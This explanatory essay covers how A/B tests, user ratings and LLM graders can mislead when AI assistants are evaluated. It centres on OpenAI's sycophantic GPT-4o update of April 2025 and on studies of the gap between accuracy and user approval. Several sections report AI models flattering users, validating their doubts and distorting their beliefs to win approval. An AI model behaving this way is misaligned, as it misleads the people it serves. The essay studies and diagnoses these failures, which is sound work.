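A trial fixes the number of users in each group, so it can only show changes in the other two factors, sessions per user and queries per session. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing sessions per user, because satisfied people come back, and reducing queries per session as long as people still complete their tasks. Suppose a fault raises queries per session from 2 to 2.3 and lowers sessions per user from 10 to 9.8. Queries per user rise by 13%, from 20 to 22.5, even though people use the search engine less often.

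Message counts for an assistant can mislead in the same way. Return visits can too, although they look like a safer measure. In 2025 they were higher for a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models partly by scoring their responses with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

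Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on stored prompts and a small A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Both gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It decided to launch based on the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions.

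The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested several candidates on users, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said users preferred the responses of the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

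OpenAI then returned to the March version, GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. An A/B test measures the difference between two versions, so it can't show that both are unacceptable.

#### Metric, duration or number of users

OpenAI's accounts suggest three possible faults in the A/B test. The best supported is that it measured the wrong things. Thumbs ratings were used in both the training and the test. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them, so counting them mainly checks whether the training worked. OpenAI also admits that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

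OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts more weight on time, saying that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A longer trial might have shown users tiring of the flattery, but people complained immediately after the launch, so someone looking for the problem could have found it within days. If the extra daily visits had continued, a longer trial with the same metrics would have favoured HH just as much.

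The small number of users in the test is the weakest explanation. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a test on even 0.1% of them would have included 500,000 people. A larger test would have made the favourable estimate more precise without changing what it measured. The full launch gave many more people a chance to complain publicly, but those who complained weren't a random sample, and the average user may have liked HH. OpenAI withdrew HH because it judged the behaviour bad, even though users in the test had rated it well.

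#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception or a bad "personality" block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers can reveal kinds of problems that nobody has thought to measure, though they aren't typical users.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic responses in early A/B tests. In a random sample of responses, the sycophantic share was 69% lower than with the latest GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying users. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052.

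This is a better measure than thumbs ratings because it measures sycophancy directly. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same grader or a similar one was used in the tests, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader penalises. OpenAI gives only relative changes for live traffic, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy remained.

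Reducing flattery did not obviously increase usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Better essays and lower ratings

Unlike the GPT-4o episode, a Microsoft Research experiment provides separate measurements of how satisfied people were and how good their work was. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 US workers to write two briefs each with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client company.

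For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen people used a version that made them plan before it wrote anything. It had panels for entering the intended reader, message and goal, followed by choices about structure and the points to cover. The other 144 people used an ordinary chat window next to an editable document. Everyone used the ordinary version for their second brief. An AI model graded all 594 essays on seven qualities, such as the strength of the argument.

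| Outcome | Effect of the planning panels (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the first brief, on a scale of 1 to 4 | +0.089 (0.023 to 0.155) |
| Quality of the second brief, after the panels were gone | +0.070 (0.004 to 0.136) |
| Helpfulness of the AI, 1 to 5 | −0.342 (−0.510 to −0.174) |
| Feeling of control, 1 to 5 | −0.251 (−0.486 to −0.017) |
| Mental load during the first brief, 1 to 10 | +0.745 (0.381 to 1.110) |

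Quality rose by 0.29 standard deviations for the first brief and 0.21 for the second. A company that judged the panels only by helpfulness ratings would have rejected them.

The lower ratings may still have been reasonable. People with the panels spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and the average gain in quality was only 3% of the scale's range, so someone with a deadline might prefer the ordinary chat. But people rated the assistant's helpfulness before they wrote the second brief, so the ratings couldn't reflect the panel group's better work on that brief, which took them almost the same time as the control group.

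The size of the gain depends on who graded the essays. Human raters' scores for 107 essays showed an advantage of 0.440 points for the first brief (0.157 to 0.724). The AI grader's scores for the same essays showed an advantage of only 0.068 (−0.076 to 0.211). The humans saw the original formatting, but the AI grader saw plain text because layout had swayed an earlier round of grading and the panel group used more headings. The human scores are too generous if headings only make a brief look organised, but if headings make it easier to use, removing them hides a real improvement. Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, but the panel group scored higher under both kinds of grading.

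### When accuracy costs approval

People may also give an assistant lower ratings for disagreeing with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy first, one given no special instructions, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers on a standard test, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

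The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of the four versions. In one study, 200 people discussed political topics with their version, and in another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

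The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. These results therefore support only the claim that ratings can penalise an assistant for being firm. They don't show that more flattery always earns more approval. The accuracy scores also come from the standard test rather than the participants' own conversations.

Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern, though without random assignment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

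Ratings were much lower when users had already acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, probably because the users hadn't noticed. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the classifier makes mistakes and people choose which conversations to rate, but it suggests that asking for a rating later would reveal some harms and miss others.

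### Delayed outcomes and independent checks of success

A company can wait to see whether a customer contacts it again, a student passes an exam or a piece of code stays in use. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, gives the example of a support assistant that succeeds if the customer needs no human help and doesn't come back about the same problem within seven days. An assistant can't easily improve this measure through flattery alone, but the measure also counts customers who gave up as successes.

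Waiting to measure outcomes has drawbacks. Kewenig and colleagues also asked participants three days later what they had written about. Those who had used the panels were more likely to remember, but only about half replied, and the estimated effect ranged from small to huge. Longer trials don't always give more precise results either. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's main metrics, the confidence interval for the percentage change did not narrow as a trial went on.

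An independent check also has to measure the outcomes that matter. At Penda Health, clinicians with the AI tool made fewer errors in their notes, but their patients' recovery did not detectably improve. Standard tests have the same weakness. In the OpenHands trial, a model could lead on coding benchmarks and still get lower ratings from users.

If the final outcome takes months to measure, a company may want to substitute a faster measure. Schultzberg argues that the company should then check whether changes that improved the fast measure in past trials also improved the slow one. A correlation between the two across individual users isn't enough. Satisfied users may return more often within every trial, but a change that makes people more satisfied could still reduce return visits, for instance by solving the whole problem at once.

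This check needs many past trials, and noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true effects on a fast automated test explain 60% of the variation in the effects on users, but the noisy estimates would put the figure at 24%. In 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, the relationship between an automated test and the live results was weak even though both measurements were precise. Schultzberg's rule would therefore have sent all of those changes to a live trial.

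### Graders that treat the two models differently

Companies often have an AI model grade sampled sessions, because experts can read only a few. If the grader makes mistakes equally often with both models being tested, the measured difference between them is too small but usually in the right direction. A grader that is more lenient with one model biases the comparison in that model's favour.

Let θ be the true share of sessions in which a model solved the problem. The grader passes a share *s* of the solved sessions and a share *f* of the unsolved ones. As Fiedler (2026) sets out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the share that passes is

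θs + (1 − θ)f.

Suppose model A solves the problem in 60% of its sessions and model B in 58%. B's failed answers are longer and sound more confident than A's, so the grader passes more of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly solved | 60% | 58% |
| Solved sessions that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Unsolved sessions that pass | 20% | 30% |
| All sessions that pass | 62.0% | 64.8% |

B appears 2.8 points better although it is 2 points worse, and grading more sessions would make the company more certain of the wrong answer. If the grader had passed 20% of unsolved sessions for both models, B would have scored 60.6% and the measured difference would have been −1.4 points, which is the true difference of −2 points multiplied by *s* − *f*, or 0.7.

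The company can correct the scores by having people label some of the sessions. Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (share that passes − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* shows how to calculate confidence intervals for this correction. But the company must measure *s* and *f* separately for each model. If it uses A's values for both, B's corrected score is (64.8 − 20) / 0.7 = 64%, and B's apparent lead grows from 2.8 to 4 points. B's own values give the correct score, (64.8 − 30) / 0.6 = 58%.

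Fiedler found a real case of this with two models that answered biology questions. For one AI grader, *s* − *f* was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, so it could barely distinguish the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler corrected the comparison using the same values of *s* and *f* for both models, one estimate had the wrong sign with high confidence.

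Labelling each model's sessions separately takes many human labels. Suppose the company grades 10,000 sessions per model automatically and people label 500 of each. If sessions are independent, the human labels alone give a standard error of about 3.1 points for the difference between models. Prediction-powered inference, the method used in the OpenHands trial, would give about 2.4 points, which is still more than the true difference of 2 points. The formula above would give about 3.5 points, because the estimates of *s* and *f* are noisy.

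Human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy (2026)* points out that calibrating a grader on faulty labels measures how often it agrees with people rather than how often it is right. When OpenAI compared its grader for factual errors with human reviewers, they agreed on 75% of claims, according to the GPT-5 System Card. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. This makes the grader more credible overall, but doesn't show whether the grader is equally accurate for both models in a comparison.

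### Harms too rare for an ordinary trial

A trial can miss rare harms even with a perfect grader, because they may not occur during the trial. Suppose model A causes serious harm in one session in 100,000, and model B causes it in two. If the company runs 10,000 sessions on each, it should expect 0.1 harmful sessions with A and 0.2 with B. The whole trial has a 74% chance of containing none. Finding none in B's 10,000 sessions would rule out only rates above about 30 in 100,000.

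If 500 million people each have one session a week after a full launch, A harms 5,000 people a week and B harms 10,000.

The sample-size formula from the Penda trial, without its allowance for clustering, gives the number of sessions per condition needed for an 80% chance of detecting that B doubles the rate:

7.85 × (0.00001 + 0.00002) / 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million.

| Harm rate with A | Harms expected in 10,000 sessions | Sessions per condition to detect a doubling |
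|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 2.4 million |

Anthropic estimates that between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 Claude conversations, depending on the topic, could severely distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A trial would have to be large to measure events this rare. Harmful sessions may also come disproportionately from a few frequent users, in which case the trial would have to be even larger.

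The grader's false alarms can hide a real difference when harms are this rare. A grader that catches every harmful session but also flags one harmless session in 1,000 would flag about 2,424 sessions for A and 2,448 for B, out of 2.4 million in each condition. Chance typically produces a gap of about 70, so the 24 extra harms could not be distinguished from chance. People would have to read nearly 5,000 flagged sessions to separate real cases from false alarms.

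A big company can run trials large enough to detect harms that affect a larger share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. If a new version doubled that share, a trial with about 34,000 users per condition, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, would probably detect the increase. Around the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so a larger trial wouldn't have helped.

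For rarer harms, developers can test the models on prompts chosen to provoke bad responses. If A fails on 2% of such prompts and B on 4%, about 1,100 responses from each model are enough to detect the difference. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Such tests can't show how often dangerous situations arise in real use, whether a model's earlier replies help to create them, or whether users fare better afterwards.

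### Guardrails and vetoes

A company can keep ratings or usage as its main outcome and protect quality with guardrail metrics, as Microsoft did in the Copilot trials. Kohavi and colleagues recommend that Bing treat revenue this way, trying to increase it only if people don't return less often. For an assistant, the guardrails could include factual errors, sycophancy in a graded sample and repeat contacts about the same problem, each with a limit on how much worse it can get, as in the trial of sales assistants.

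Guardrail metrics can't catch a problem that nobody has thought to measure, so OpenAI now gives more weight to its testers' impressions. The testers were right about HH, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A company could find out by recording testers' verdicts before each A/B test, including on the versions they liked, and comparing them with what happened after launch.
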